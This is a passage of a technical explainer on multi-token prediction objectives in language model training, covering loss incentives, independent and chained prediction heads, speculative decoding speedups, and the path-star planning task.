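# Multi-token prediction objectives in language model training and their incentive effects

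## What a language model's training loss rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program can write new text by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. Developers train most language models by next-token prediction, in which the network receives real text up to some point and training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually follows. Multi-token prediction (MTP) is a family of training methods in which the network predicts several future tokens from each point instead of only the next one.

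Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, still described next-token loss as the basis of most widely adopted models. Multi-token losses are also in production use, and *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 among the large models that have adopted them. People usually hope that a model trained to predict further ahead will also plan further ahead, though a common worry is that it will come to favor text that is easy to predict. Whether either happens depends on what lowers the loss, the number that training reduces, and working that out takes a little probability theory.

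### Tokens and the chain rule

A model's tokens come from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Aynetdinov and Akbik trained some models on a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments and others on raw bytes, with a vocabulary of 320. Their training text came to about 1.7 billion tokens with the larger vocabulary and 5.9 billion with the smaller one, so a token from the larger vocabulary covered roughly three and a half bytes on average. Predicting four tokens ahead can therefore mean predicting a short phrase or barely more than a syllable, depending on the vocabulary.

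The probability of a whole text breaks up into next-token probabilities. For three tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over texts and involves no approximation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, drew the consequence that for every distribution over sequences there is a next-token predictor which reproduces it exactly when a program samples from it token by token. Predicting one token at a time is no obstacle, in principle, to writing text that somebody planned.

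A very small language makes the later arguments easier to check. Every document in it starts with the same story opening, and two tokens follow. With probability 0.9 the first of them is "s", which begins a proper story, and the second is then one of 100 tokens, all equally likely. With probability 0.1 the first token is "a", and the second is then always "a" again. (The example and every figure computed from it are original derivations, not published results.)

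By the chain rule, each particular story pair has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and "a a" has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Nine in ten documents are stories, but the most likely pair is the dull "a a", which is about eleven times as likely as any given story. Many training methods differ in how they treat this case.

### Cross-entropy and proper losses

The standard loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.105 nats for a probability of 0.9, 2.303 for 0.1, 4.605 for 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1. The cross-entropy is the average of this loss over real text.

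Even a perfect model has some loss, because the text itself is uncertain. This minimum average loss is the entropy of the text. In the small language, a perfect model's average loss on the first token is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. Its loss on the second token is 4.605 nats after "s" and zero after "a", which averages 4.145 nats. The lowest possible total is 0.325 + 4.145 = 4.470 nats.

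The logarithmic loss is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. Many plausible losses lack this property. Suppose the loss on a token were one minus its probability. On the first token of the small language, giving "s" its true probability of 0.9 would produce an average loss of 0.18, while giving it a probability of 1 would produce only 0.10. A model trained this way would give the "a" documents zero probability.

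Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, list other strictly proper losses, such as the Brier score, which is built on squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The logarithmic loss is more practical for whole texts because it is the only proper loss, up to rescaling and constants, that depends only on the probability of what occurred. The others also depend on the probabilities of other possible texts, which are too numerous for any computer to list. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the other losses token by token. The sum of strictly proper token losses is lowest only when every next-token distribution is right, which by the chain rule makes the probability of every whole text right too.

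### Teacher forcing

During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the first token of a document is "s", but the model put most of its probability on "a". The loss penalizes that mistake once, and the model then predicts the second token from the real "s". *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes that teacher forcing also lets a computer score all positions of a document in parallel, since no prediction depends on the model's output at another position.

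During generation, the model samples a token, appends it to the text and continues from the result, so a bad token stays in the context. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this process must be distinguished from training. A common criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors compound during generation. At an error rate of 0.01 per token, for example, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 0.87. This criticism assumes that training produced an accurate next-token predictor, which Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt for some tasks. The chain rule establishes only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it.

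### Trunk, head and gradient

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes how a language model usually turns text into probabilities. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers. A transformer, the standard network design for language, processes these lists layer by layer and produces an internal state at every position. A last layer turns that state into one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In work on multi-token prediction, the shared body of the network is called the trunk, and a small output part that predicts one position is called a head. An ordinary model has one head, while multi-token models typically have several on the same trunk.

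Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, and each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss along every path of operations that contributed to it, so the loss can shape only what lies on those paths.

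In a transformer, some of these paths run backwards through the text, because the computation at a later position reads internal states from earlier positions through attention. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write the full gradient as a sum over pairs of positions i and j, with j equal to i or later. Each term is the effect of the weights used at position i on the loss at position j. The terms with j later than i train the network to compute information at position i that is useful for its later predictions. To study these terms, Wu and colleagues removed them, which amounts to placing a stop-gradient (a point past which the training signal does not go back) between positions.

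However, the model's predictions during training don't affect which tokens appear in the input at later positions, because those tokens come from the document. For example, raising the probability of "a" at the first position does not change the input text at the second.

### What changes when the target is several tokens long

The most direct multi-token loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the next n tokens together. The logarithm turns the chain rule's product into a sum:

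−log P(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₙ | x₁, …, xₜ) = −log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) − … − log P(xₜ₊ₙ | x₁, …, xₜ₊ₙ₋₁).

Every term on the right is an ordinary teacher-forced next-token loss. In the small language, a story pair has a loss of −log 0.009 = 4.711 nats and "a a" has a loss of 2.303 nats. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is 4.470 nats, which is the same total as before, and the ideal solution is also the same.

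A slightly stronger result holds when the same network supplies all the terms. If training applies the joint loss at every position of a long document, each token appears in n overlapping windows, except near the ends. The joint loss is then n times the next-token loss, and its gradient points the same way (derived here), so predicting more tokens doesn't change what training rewards. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) reports a related practical problem in which a model given the real intermediate tokens can rely on them and "fall back to the next-token prediction mode".

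A multi-token loss that leaves the ideal solution unchanged can still have an effect in four ways. One is through limited capacity. Real networks have finitely many weights, and training may stop short of the best setting, so the loss can change which imperfect solution the network reaches. Ahn and colleagues use this deliberately by making the later predictions pass through the trunk's state at a single position, with only a light extra module to process the intermediate tokens. The state then has to hold more information about what follows.

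When a model's capacity is limited, extra heads can also make its next-token predictions worse. Aynetdinov and Akbik compared next-token models with models that had four simple heads, measuring only how well each predicted the next token on unseen text. With four heads, the loss rose from 1.08 to 1.19 bits per byte at 1.3 billion weights, and from 1.03 to 1.12 at 3 billion. Extra heads do not change the ideal answer for the next-token head, so the increase must come from the limits of the network or of its training, which in these runs was a single pass over a fairly small corpus. Aynetdinov and Akbik attribute it to the number of weights, which restricts how much information about future tokens a small model can hold. Their byte-level results fit that explanation, since four bytes are not much more than one ordinary token, and the smaller byte-level model's loss rose only from 1.14 to 1.16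 with four heads.

The format of the prediction can also change. A network might predict each future token separately, without being given the token before it. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) uses independent heads of this kind, and the sum above does not describe their loss. The context can change too, if the model has to continue from a blank or from its own output. The target can also change, if the loss compares the model's output with something other than real text, such as a second model's probabilities.

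### Three questions to put to a loss

A method's name rarely shows which of these openings it uses. For example, "predicts four tokens at once" can describe losses with quite different incentives. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what text the model conditions on, where the target comes from, and where the gradient flows.

In teacher-forced next-token prediction, the model conditions on real text and learns to predict the next token of that text. The gradient flows through the network's internal computation, including attention to earlier positions, but not through the selection of tokens. The joint loss on n tokens also takes its context and targets from real text, and its gradient follows the same path, which helps explain why it changes so little.

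Two methods may both let a model write a few words and then compute a loss on what follows, but differ in whether gradients pass through the choice of those words. This difference is the easiest to overlook. One method treats the words as fixed input, so the training signal stops there. The other uses a gradient through sampling, which makes the model more or less likely to emit a word depending on what the word led to later. Without this gradient or a substitute, a loss cannot directly train a model to choose words for their consequences.

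### Three kinds of looking ahead

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023, AI Alignment Forum) distinguishes three things people may mean when they ask whether a language model "plans". The distinction matters here because a loss can reward one of them while neither rewarding nor penalizing another.

A model may compute information about later tokens because its prediction of the next token depends on them. To predict a strong chess player's move, it helps to work out the likely replies. Gloeckle and colleagues give a grammatical example from the German poet Hölderlin: "Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?" The final verb, "genügen", requires the dative case, which determines the endings of "meiner" and "durstenden" several words earlier. A model that predicts those endings well has in some sense already predicted the verb. Plain next-token training fully rewards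 this computation. *Internal Planning in Language Models (2025)* reports that models trained with either next-token or multi-token losses contained information about later tokens when the task required it.

A network can also spend capacity on later predictions by computing something at one position that is useless for the current token but helps with later ones. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching, and contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the computation that helps now happens to help later too. Unlike breadcrumbs, pre-caching can force the network to give up accuracy on the current token, but only if its capacity is limited. Teacher-forced training can reward pre-caching through the gradient terms that link a later loss to earlier computation. In a comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld illustrated this with three components: one digests the context, a second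 uses the digest to predict the first token, and a third uses the digest and the real first token to predict the second token. Both losses train the first component, so if it is small, it will give up some accuracy on one token to gain more on the other.

Steering means choosing a token because it makes later tokens easier to predict, rather than because it is likely to come next. In the small language, a model that steers would favour "a", since "a" makes the second token certain. Teacher forcing does not reward this. If the model raises the probability of "a" from 0.1 to 0.5, its average loss on the first token rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Its loss on the second token stays at 4.145, because nine in ten real documents still continue with "s" and the model still has to predict what follows. The total loss therefore rises from 4.470 to 4.838 nats.

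In Oesterheld's version, too, the component that predicts the first token gains nothing by favouring the value that makes the second trivial to predict. He adds that if the component that predicts the second token were fed the model's own first token during training, training would push the part they share to influence that first token in ways that make the second easier to predict, unless a stop-gradient blocked the signal.

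## How several tokens are predicted at once

A network that predicts several tokens from one point in a text has to produce several probability distributions. Designs differ mainly in whether the part that predicts the second token receives the first token as input. If it doesn't, each prediction can be right on its own but inconsistent with the others. None of these designs rewards steering as long as its training contexts and targets come from real documents. They differ in how coherent their output is, how fast they generate, and how much information about the future the trunk has to hold.

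### A shared trunk with independent heads

In the design of Gloeckle and colleagues, the trunk processes the real text up to position t once, and n heads each read the result. Head 1 predicts the next token, as in an ordinary model. Head 4 predicts the token four places ahead without receiving the three in between. Each head is one transformer layer, and all heads share the last layer. For head i,

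P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ) = softmax(f_u(f_i(f_s(x₁, …, xₜ)))),

where f_s stands for the trunk, f_i for the head and f_u for the shared last layer. For every head they added, the researchers removed one layer from the trunk, so their multi-token and next-token models had the same number of weights.

The training loss adds up the cross-entropies of all heads at all positions:

L = −Σₜ [log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log P(xₜ₊ₙ | x₁, …, xₜ)].

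This sum is much like the joint loss on n tokens, but every term uses only the context up to xₜ and leaves out the real tokens between xₜ and the one being predicted. Gloeckle and colleagues derive the sum from the joint loss by assuming that the future tokens are independent of one another given the trunk's state, which is rarely true of real text.

Running several heads takes a lot of memory, because each head produces a score for every vocabulary entry. With a vocabulary of 32,000, four heads produce 128,000 scores per position, while the internal state of the 7-billion-weight model has only 4,096 numbers. Training also requires a gradient for every score. To save memory, the software runs the trunk once and then handles the heads one at a time. For each head, it computes the scores and the loss, works backwards to the trunk's state, adds the resulting gradient to a running total, and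 deletes the scores before starting the next head. It then uses the total for a single backward pass through the trunk.

Running the heads one at a time makes peak memory grow with V + d instead of nV + d, where n is the number of heads, V the vocabulary size and d the length of the internal state. The resulting gradient is the same as if all heads had run together, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With four heads, training took 7% longer than next-token training for a model with 6.7 billion weights and 22% longer for one with 0.3 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues attribute this overhead to how their software handles communication between processors, which they consider fixable.

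Each head's error updates the trunk but not the other heads. The loss of head 2 does not depend on the probabilities from head 1, so training does not reward head 1 for favouring a token that would make the following one easy to predict.

The researchers also tried linking the heads. In their "causal" variant, each later head takes the previous head's output as its input. An "anticausal" variant starts with the most distant token and works back towards the next one. Neither was consistently better than independent heads. Even in the causal variant, the second head has no input that distinguishes "s" from "a" as the first token (derived here). The output it receives from the first head is an internal state, which the network computes from the shared context alone, before the program picks any token.

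### Why independent heads learn marginals

Each head has a proper loss, which is lowest when the head outputs the true probabilities of its token given its context. The second head's context does not include the first predicted token, so the true probabilities are marginal, averaged over everything that token might have been.

*Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence of predicting tokens independently with two training sentences, "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion meat". After "The zookeeper fed the", a perfect first head gives "panda" and "lion" half the probability each, and a perfect second head does the same for "bamboo" and "meat". If a program samples both words at once, then half the time the panda gets meat or the lion gets bamboo. This happens even though each head's distribution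 is correct, because two independent distributions cannot express which words go together.

For example, documents in the small language from the previous section continue with "s" and one of 100 story tokens, or with "a" and another "a", which is not among the 100. The first head's lowest loss is 0.325 nats, as before. The second head should give each story token a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "a" a probability of 0.1. Its average loss is then 0.9 × 4.711 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 4.470 nats, and the total for both heads is 4.795 nats.

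A model that receives the first token before it predicts the second can reach a total loss of 4.470 nats. The difference of 0.325 nats is the mutual information of the two tokens, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In this language the second token determines the first, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the first token. More data or a larger network cannot remove the difference, because it comes from predicting the second token without the first.

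When a program samples from both heads, it writes "s a" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "a" followed by a story token with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 18% of its pairs never occur in the data. It writes "a a" only 1% of the time, although 10% of real documents contain it. Always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding) is worse, because the output is always "s a", a pair that never occurs in the data. The first head's most likely token is "s", with probability 0.9, and the second head's is "a", whose probability of 0.1 is higher than any single story token's 0.009.

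Independent predictions can also cause repeated words. Suppose a sentence has two equally good translations, "he left yesterday" and "yesterday he left". The first word is "he" or "yesterday", the second "left" or "he", and the third "yesterday" or "left", each with probability one half. Independent sampling produces eight equally likely outputs. Two are the correct translations, and the other six repeat a word, as in "he he left" or "yesterday he yesterday" (derived here).

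Machine translation researchers encountered this problem well before multi-token language models became common. In 2018, Jiatao Gu and colleagues described it in non-autoregressive translation, in which a system writes all the words of a sentence in parallel. Many later systems of this kind revised their first output in further passes so that each word could depend on the others.

This kind of repetition appears only when a program combines the heads' outputs without checking them against each other. It does not come from a preference for predictable text. Each head predicts the correct frequencies for its own position, and the loss does not favor repeated words.

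### What the extra heads add to the trunk's training

A program can avoid incompatible tokens by generating with head 1 alone, which is the basic way to use the models of Gloeckle and colleagues. The other heads then matter only because their losses helped to shape the trunk. To explain why this might help, the researchers split the two heads' ideal loss into parts. With X for the next token, Y for the one after it, H for entropy and I for mutual information,

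H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + 2·I(X; Y) + H(Y | X).

In the small language, the three parts are 0, 0.650 and 4.145 nats, which add up to 4.795. Gloeckle and colleagues set aside the last part, H(Y | X), because it appears again as an ordinary next-token loss at the following position. Predicting X alone gives a loss of H(X) = H(X | Y) + I(X; Y), which includes the mutual information once, while the loss with two heads includes it twice. They conclude that the extra head puts more weight on tokens that constrain what follows. A choice between "s" and "a" would matter more than a choice between two synonyms.

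However, these entropies are properties of the text, and training cannot change them, so an argument about training has to concern the model's errors. The paper's appendix gives such an argument, using a "relative mutual information" that compares the model's joint distribution with one that treats the two tokens as independent. For a model made of independent heads, these two distributions are the same, so the relative mutual information is zero and the equation reduces to the loss being equal to itself (derived here). The doubled weight appears only if the model has some richer joint distribution whose marginals match the heads. The argument is therefore an intuition about what might help, and the paper presents it under the heading of speculation.

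A more direct objection, from Ahn and colleagues, is that predicting marginals can take less information than predicting the joint distribution. In their example, a sequence of seven bits begins with four independent coin flips. The last three bits copy the first three if the fourth is 1 and invert them if it is 0.

In this example, a model has read the first three bits of a seven-bit sequence. Whatever those bits were, each of the remaining four is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only two of the 16 possible endings can follow, however, and a model needs all three earlier bits to identify them. Independent heads can reach their lowest loss by always giving 0 and 1 a probability of one half, so their loss does not train the trunk to store the first three bits at this position. The heads' lowest total loss is 2.773 nats, compared with 0.693 for a joint prediction, and sampling from the heads produces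 a valid ending one time in eight (derived here).

Marginal predictions may still be useful for training despite this extreme case, because in ordinary text the context changes the marginal probabilities of many words several places ahead. A story about a zoo makes "bamboo" more likely than "carburettor", even if the head cannot predict whether the animal is a panda. The example shows only that a trunk can give its independent heads all the information they can use without capturing how the future tokens fit together.

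### Chained modules in DeepSeek-V3

The direct remedy is to give each later prediction the tokens before it. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, uses a chain of extra modules for this. The first module combines the trunk's state hᵢ at position i with the real next token:

h′ᵢ = M · [norm(hᵢ) ; norm(Emb(tᵢ₊₁))].

Emb(tᵢ₊₁) is the lookup table's list of numbers for the token, "norm" rescales a list to a standard size, and the square brackets join the two lists. The learned matrix M compresses the joined list back to the original length. A transformer block then processes these combined states, and the output layer turns the result into probabilities for tᵢ₊₂. The module shares its lookup table and output layer with the main model.

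The general design allows D modules. Module k takes the state from module k − 1, adds the real token tᵢ₊ₖ and predicts tᵢ₊ₖ₊₁. The extra loss is the average of the modules' cross-entropies multiplied by a weight λ:

L_MTP = (λ / D) · (L₁ + … + L_D).

DeepSeek-V3 uses D = 1, so each position predicts the next token and the one after it. The weight λ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. Developers can remove the module after training without affecting how the main model works.

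In the small language, the module receives the real "s" or "a" before it predicts the second token. Its lowest possible loss is 4.605 nats after "s" and zero after "a", or 4.145 on average. The total for both tokens is again 4.470 nats, without the 0.325 that independent heads add. At generation time, the module receives the token that the main model has just sampled, so an ideal module never continues "s" with "a".

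Chaining does not reward steering either, because the token that enters the module during training comes from the document, not the main model. The gradient of the module's loss flows through M into the trunk's state, so it can only train the trunk to prepare information for the second token.

Ahn and colleagues criticise the chain for weakening this preparation. The module contains its own transformer block, which reads the states and tokens at all earlier positions, so the trunk's state at position i does not have to contain everything the module needs. In the seven-bit example, the module could look up the first three bits after receiving the fourth. A chain therefore models the joint distribution correctly without forcing any single state to encode a plan. Each additional module also adds compute, because it processes the whole sequence again.

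### Joint prediction through a bottleneck

To keep the dependence between tokens and still force information into one state, Ahn and colleagues restrict what the later predictions can read. Their joint multi-token prediction adds the following loss to the ordinary one:

(1 / D) · Σᵢ −log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ, …, xₜ₊ᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to D.

The trunk's state just before token xₜ is hₜ₋₁. Each later prediction receives this state and the real tokens between it and the predicted token, but no states from earlier positions. A small module named Fetch adds a scaled copy of hₜ₋₁ to each token's embedding, and a single attention layer combines the few resulting vectors. In the seven-bit example, the state after three bits would therefore have to contain all three bits.

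On the small language, this design and the chain have the same lowest total loss, 4.470 nats, and an ideal version of either produces only pairs that exist. They differ in where the network has to keep its information, which matters only when there is a longer context to remember.

The added module adds few weights. In Ahn and colleagues' small models for a path-finding task, the base network had 10.7 million weights. Predicting eight tokens further ahead raised this to 11.3 million with the bottleneck, 16.0 million with independent heads and 17.8 million with a DeepSeek-style chain.

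On ordinary text, the researchers ran only what they call a sanity check, with a model of 162 million weights and 5 billion training tokens. The next-token loss rose from 3.062 to 3.100 when the model also predicted one extra token, and to 3.119 when it predicted four. In the one-token case, the loss on the extra token was 3.742, even though the module received the real token before it. An ordinary model would score about 3.06 on the same tokens, since each is also the next token from the following position. The gap of nearly 0.7 comes from predicting with one state and a light module instead of running the whole trunk again. The researchers had not tuned the design for language, so a better version might narrow the gap.

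### Registers, masks and random numbers as input

Developers can add special tokens to the network's input instead of adding parts to its end. The network then uses its full depth for the extra predictions, and an already trained model needs few new weights.

Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, insert a special token, a register, after each ordinary training token. For every training sequence, the method draws a distance d at random, and the register after xₜ has to predict xₜ₊d. All registers share one embedding. The network can tell how far ahead to predict only from the register's position number, which is t + d − 1, the position of the ordinary token that would normally predict xₜ₊d. The total loss is

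L = (1 − a) · L_next + a · L_register,

where the constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two tasks.

Ordinary tokens cannot attend to registers, so the registers do not directly affect next-token predictions. Registers can attend to earlier ordinary tokens but not to each other, so each one predicts a marginal distribution, as an independent head does. In the small language, the lowest possible loss for a register that predicts the second token from the opening is 4.470 nats, the same as for the second independent head. This does not lead to impossible pairs in generated text, because developers remove the registers after training and generate from the ordinary tokens alone.

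The register's loss still shapes the rest of the network because its gradient flows back through attention into the states of earlier ordinary tokens. This can train those states to hold information about a token several places ahead. Training sequences become about twice as long, but the compute required does not rise with the distance d. Gerontopoulos and colleagues designed registers largely for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Separate heads are less suited to fine-tuning because they add many weights that must be trained from scratch.

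Mask tokens look similar but serve a different purpose, because they remain in use during generation. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) append k masks to the text and train the network to fill them with the next tokens. Their motivating example is the prompt "what is two plus two?" followed by meaningless placeholders. A model without special training ranked the correct later tokens among its top 200 candidates at the placeholder positions, and training with masks moved them into the top 10. One short prompt with an obvious answer is weak evidence about text in general, but the result shows that some information about later tokens was present in the model before any multi-token training.

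The network computes all mask states in one pass, before the program has chosen any of the new tokens. Sampling from them directly would bring back the zookeeper's problem. Samragh and colleagues therefore add a small sampler that combines each mask's state z with the token chosen just before it:

scores = W · MLP([Emb(y_previous) ; z]),

where MLP is a two-layer network and W the model's usual output layer. The sampler is cheap enough to run one token at a time. In the small language, it receives "s" before it picks the second token, so it can avoid "s a".

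However, the only earlier token the sampler takes as input is the most recent one. Suppose the training sentences are "fed the panda some bamboo" and "fed the lion some meat". When the sampler picks the last word, its inputs are "some" and a mask state that the network computed before "panda" or "lion" was chosen. Even an ideal sampler of this kind would choose the wrong food half the time (derived here). DeepSeek-V3's chain would avoid this if it had enough modules, because each module passes its state to the next.

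The new weights are active only at mask positions and the original weights stay fixed, so ordinary next-token predictions do not change. An additional loss trains each mask's state to be closer to the state that the ordinary model computes for the same prediction when it has the real preceding tokens. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the ordinary state. It would be essential if the original weights could change, because without it, training could lower the loss by making the ordinary states easier for the masks to match.

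Kirchenbauer and colleagues also use masks, but without a sampler. They try to make the parallel tokens compatible by having a second model score the first model's output. This changes the source of the training target, and therefore the incentives.

A parallel design can also keep the dependence if the program draws its random numbers before the network runs. Parallel Token Prediction, which Draxler and colleagues proposed in 2025, moves these numbers from the sampling step to the network's input. In the small language, the program could draw two numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 and give both to the network. The first token is "s" if u₁ is below 0.9, and "a" otherwise. The second prediction can apply the same rule to u₁ to work out the first token, then use u₂ to select a story token if the first token is "s", or output "a" if it is not. The network can compute both tokens at the same time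 because the random numbers already determine them, and the tokens always match because both predictions use u₁.

### Checking drafts with speculative decoding

Extra predictions can speed up generation even if they sometimes clash, as long as they are checked. In speculative decoding, a predictor that needs little compute drafts several tokens, and the full model then checks the whole draft in one pass, the same way it processes a text in training. When the model's own extra heads produce the draft, the method is called self-speculative decoding.

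With greedy decoding, the program checks the draft by appending it to the text and running the model once, which gives the model's most likely token at each position. The program keeps the drafted tokens from left to right until one differs from the model's, then replaces that token with the model's and discards the rest of the draft. Each pass yields at least one token, and the final text is the same as if the model had generated it one token at a time.

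Sampling needs a different rule, because two random draws can differ without either being wrong. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) uses the method that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published in 2023. Let q(x) be the draft's probability for a token x, and p(x) the full model's probability for x given the preceding tokens. The program accepts the drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, in proportion to the difference. The resulting tokens follow the full model's distribution exactly.

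In the small language, suppose the first token is "s" and the independent second head drafts the next one. With probability 0.9 it drafts a story token, which the program always accepts because p (0.01) is greater than q (0.009). With probability 0.1 it drafts "a", which the program always rejects because p is zero. If the first token is "a", the program accepts a drafted "a" and rejects any story token, so it accepts one draft in ten. Overall, the program accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of drafts. The rejected 18% are exactly the impossible pairs from before. Speculative decoding keeps these pairs out of the output, but drafting and rejecting them takes time.

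In this language, the check would accept every draft from an ideal chained module, because the module receives the first token before it drafts the second. With independent heads and greedy decoding, the second head would always draft "a" after "s", and the check would reject it every time.

Real text is much kinder to independent heads. Gloeckle and colleagues counted how many tokens each pass of a four-head, 7-billion-weight model produced under greedy decoding:

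| Heads in use | Code | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.12 | 3.09 |

With all four heads, generation was about 3.0 times as fast on code and 2.7 times as fast on Wikipedia and book text. Many tokens are nearly certain several places ahead, such as the rest of a long word or the closing part of a line of code. Their marginal and conditional probabilities are almost the same, so predicting them independently loses little accuracy. Predicted tokens are likely to clash where the text could take several different directions. The extra heads also increase speed more when tokens are short. A byte-level model with eight heads generated text 6.4 times as fast as it did one byte at a time.

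A rejected draft also wastes the predictions that follow it. In the simple version, which Samragh and colleagues call linear decoding, the masks come after the whole draft. If the check fails partway through, the model's predictions at those masks build on rejected text, and the next pass has no draft to check. Their "quadratic" version puts k masks after every drafted token, so that a new draft is ready wherever the check stops. This takes k² masks instead of k, or 64 instead of 8 for a draft of eight tokens. The researchers consider this acceptable because k is much smaller than the length of the text. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, generation was nearly 5 times as fast on code and mathematics and about 2.5 times as fast on general chat.

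Some systems skip the second check and accept any drafted token whose own probability is above a threshold. This saves work but gives up the guarantee that the output stays the same. Owodunni and colleagues tried it with byte-level models of 373 million weights and a threshold of 0.9. The models accepted 58 to 65% of the bytes drafted by independent heads, depending on the task. They accepted 46 to 52% with the researchers' own design, which predicts the bytes of a learned segment together, but that design gave better results at similar speeds. The researchers conclude that independent heads often assign high probability to wrong bytes, and attribute this to the assumption of independence.

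The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the paper's own design also predicts the bytes of a segment in parallel, without giving one prediction the byte chosen for another. The design differs from the independent heads in using attention layers and in aligning its predictions with segments of the text, and either difference could account for some of the improvement. A second test with the same design shows the danger of unchecked drafts more clearly. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 made generation about 10% faster but reduced average task performance by about 3 points. With full speculative checking, performance stayed constant however many bytes the model drafted, and speed rose by 29 to 37% as the draft grew from three bytes to seven or eight.

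A model that writes more predictable text will have more of its drafts accepted, but the designs used by Gloeckle and colleagues and in DeepSeek-V3 give it no incentive to do so. Their training loss contains only predictions of real text, and developers measure the acceptance rate after training. A reward for accepted drafts could create this incentive if its gradient reached the main model's choice of tokens.

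### Use in released models

DeepSeek-V3, a large production model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with the single extra module throughout. Its developers intended the module mainly to improve the main model. In comparisons at two smaller sizes, most benchmark scores rose even though they discarded the module before testing. When the module was used for drafting instead, 85 to 90% of its tokens passed the check across different kinds of text, and the model produced 1.8 times as many tokens per second. With one drafted token per pass, that acceptance rate allows at most 1.85 to 1.90 times the speed, so little of the possible gain was lost.

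Developers can also train a finished model to predict several tokens at once, which costs much less than training a new one. Samragh and colleagues did this with Tulu3-8B, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The effect on the model's writing depends on the method. Samragh's group left the original next-token predictions unchanged and used them to check every draft. Kirchenbauer's group retrained the model itself and accepted its confident predictions without a separate check. Its models generated text more than three times as fast, and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by less than 5%.

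## Planning tasks that next-token training fails and multi-token training can solve

Ordinary text is a poor test of whether a model looked ahead, because the last few words are often enough to predict a sensible next one. Researchers have therefore built small artificial tasks in which the first token of the answer depends on later ones. On some of these tasks, models trained with next-token prediction do no better than guessing, while the same kind of network trained with a multi-token loss can score almost perfectly. An ideal next-token model would also solve these tasks, so the two objectives differ in which solutions training finds.

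### The path-star task

The best-known of these tasks comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan. It uses a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), in which several arms of equal length lead outwards from one start node and never meet. Each node has a random number as its name. The model receives all the edges in random order, then the start node and a goal, which is always the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from start to goal. A small graph with two arms looks like this:

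```
      3 → 9 → 4
    ↗
  7
    ↘
      5 → 1 → 8  (goal)
```

The prompt might list the edges as 9→4, 5→1, 7→3, 1→8, 7→5, 3→9, followed by the start 7 and the goal 8. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

Only the step after 7 involves a choice, because 5 leads outwards only to 1, and 1 only to 8. From 7, the list has edges to both 3 and 5, and neither number shows where its arm ends. The model can follow the arms outwards until it finds the one that ends at 8, or it can work backwards from 8, which is simpler because the backward path has no branches. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that producing this single token requires the model to find the goal in the graph and trace its arm back to the centre.

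In each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained and tested models on graphs with the same number and length of arms, so unfamiliar graph sizes can't explain a model's failure.

### How the revealed path removes the training signal

Under teacher forcing, the model already has 5 in its input when it learns to predict 1, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 5 and copy the node at its other end. It can find 8 from 1 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

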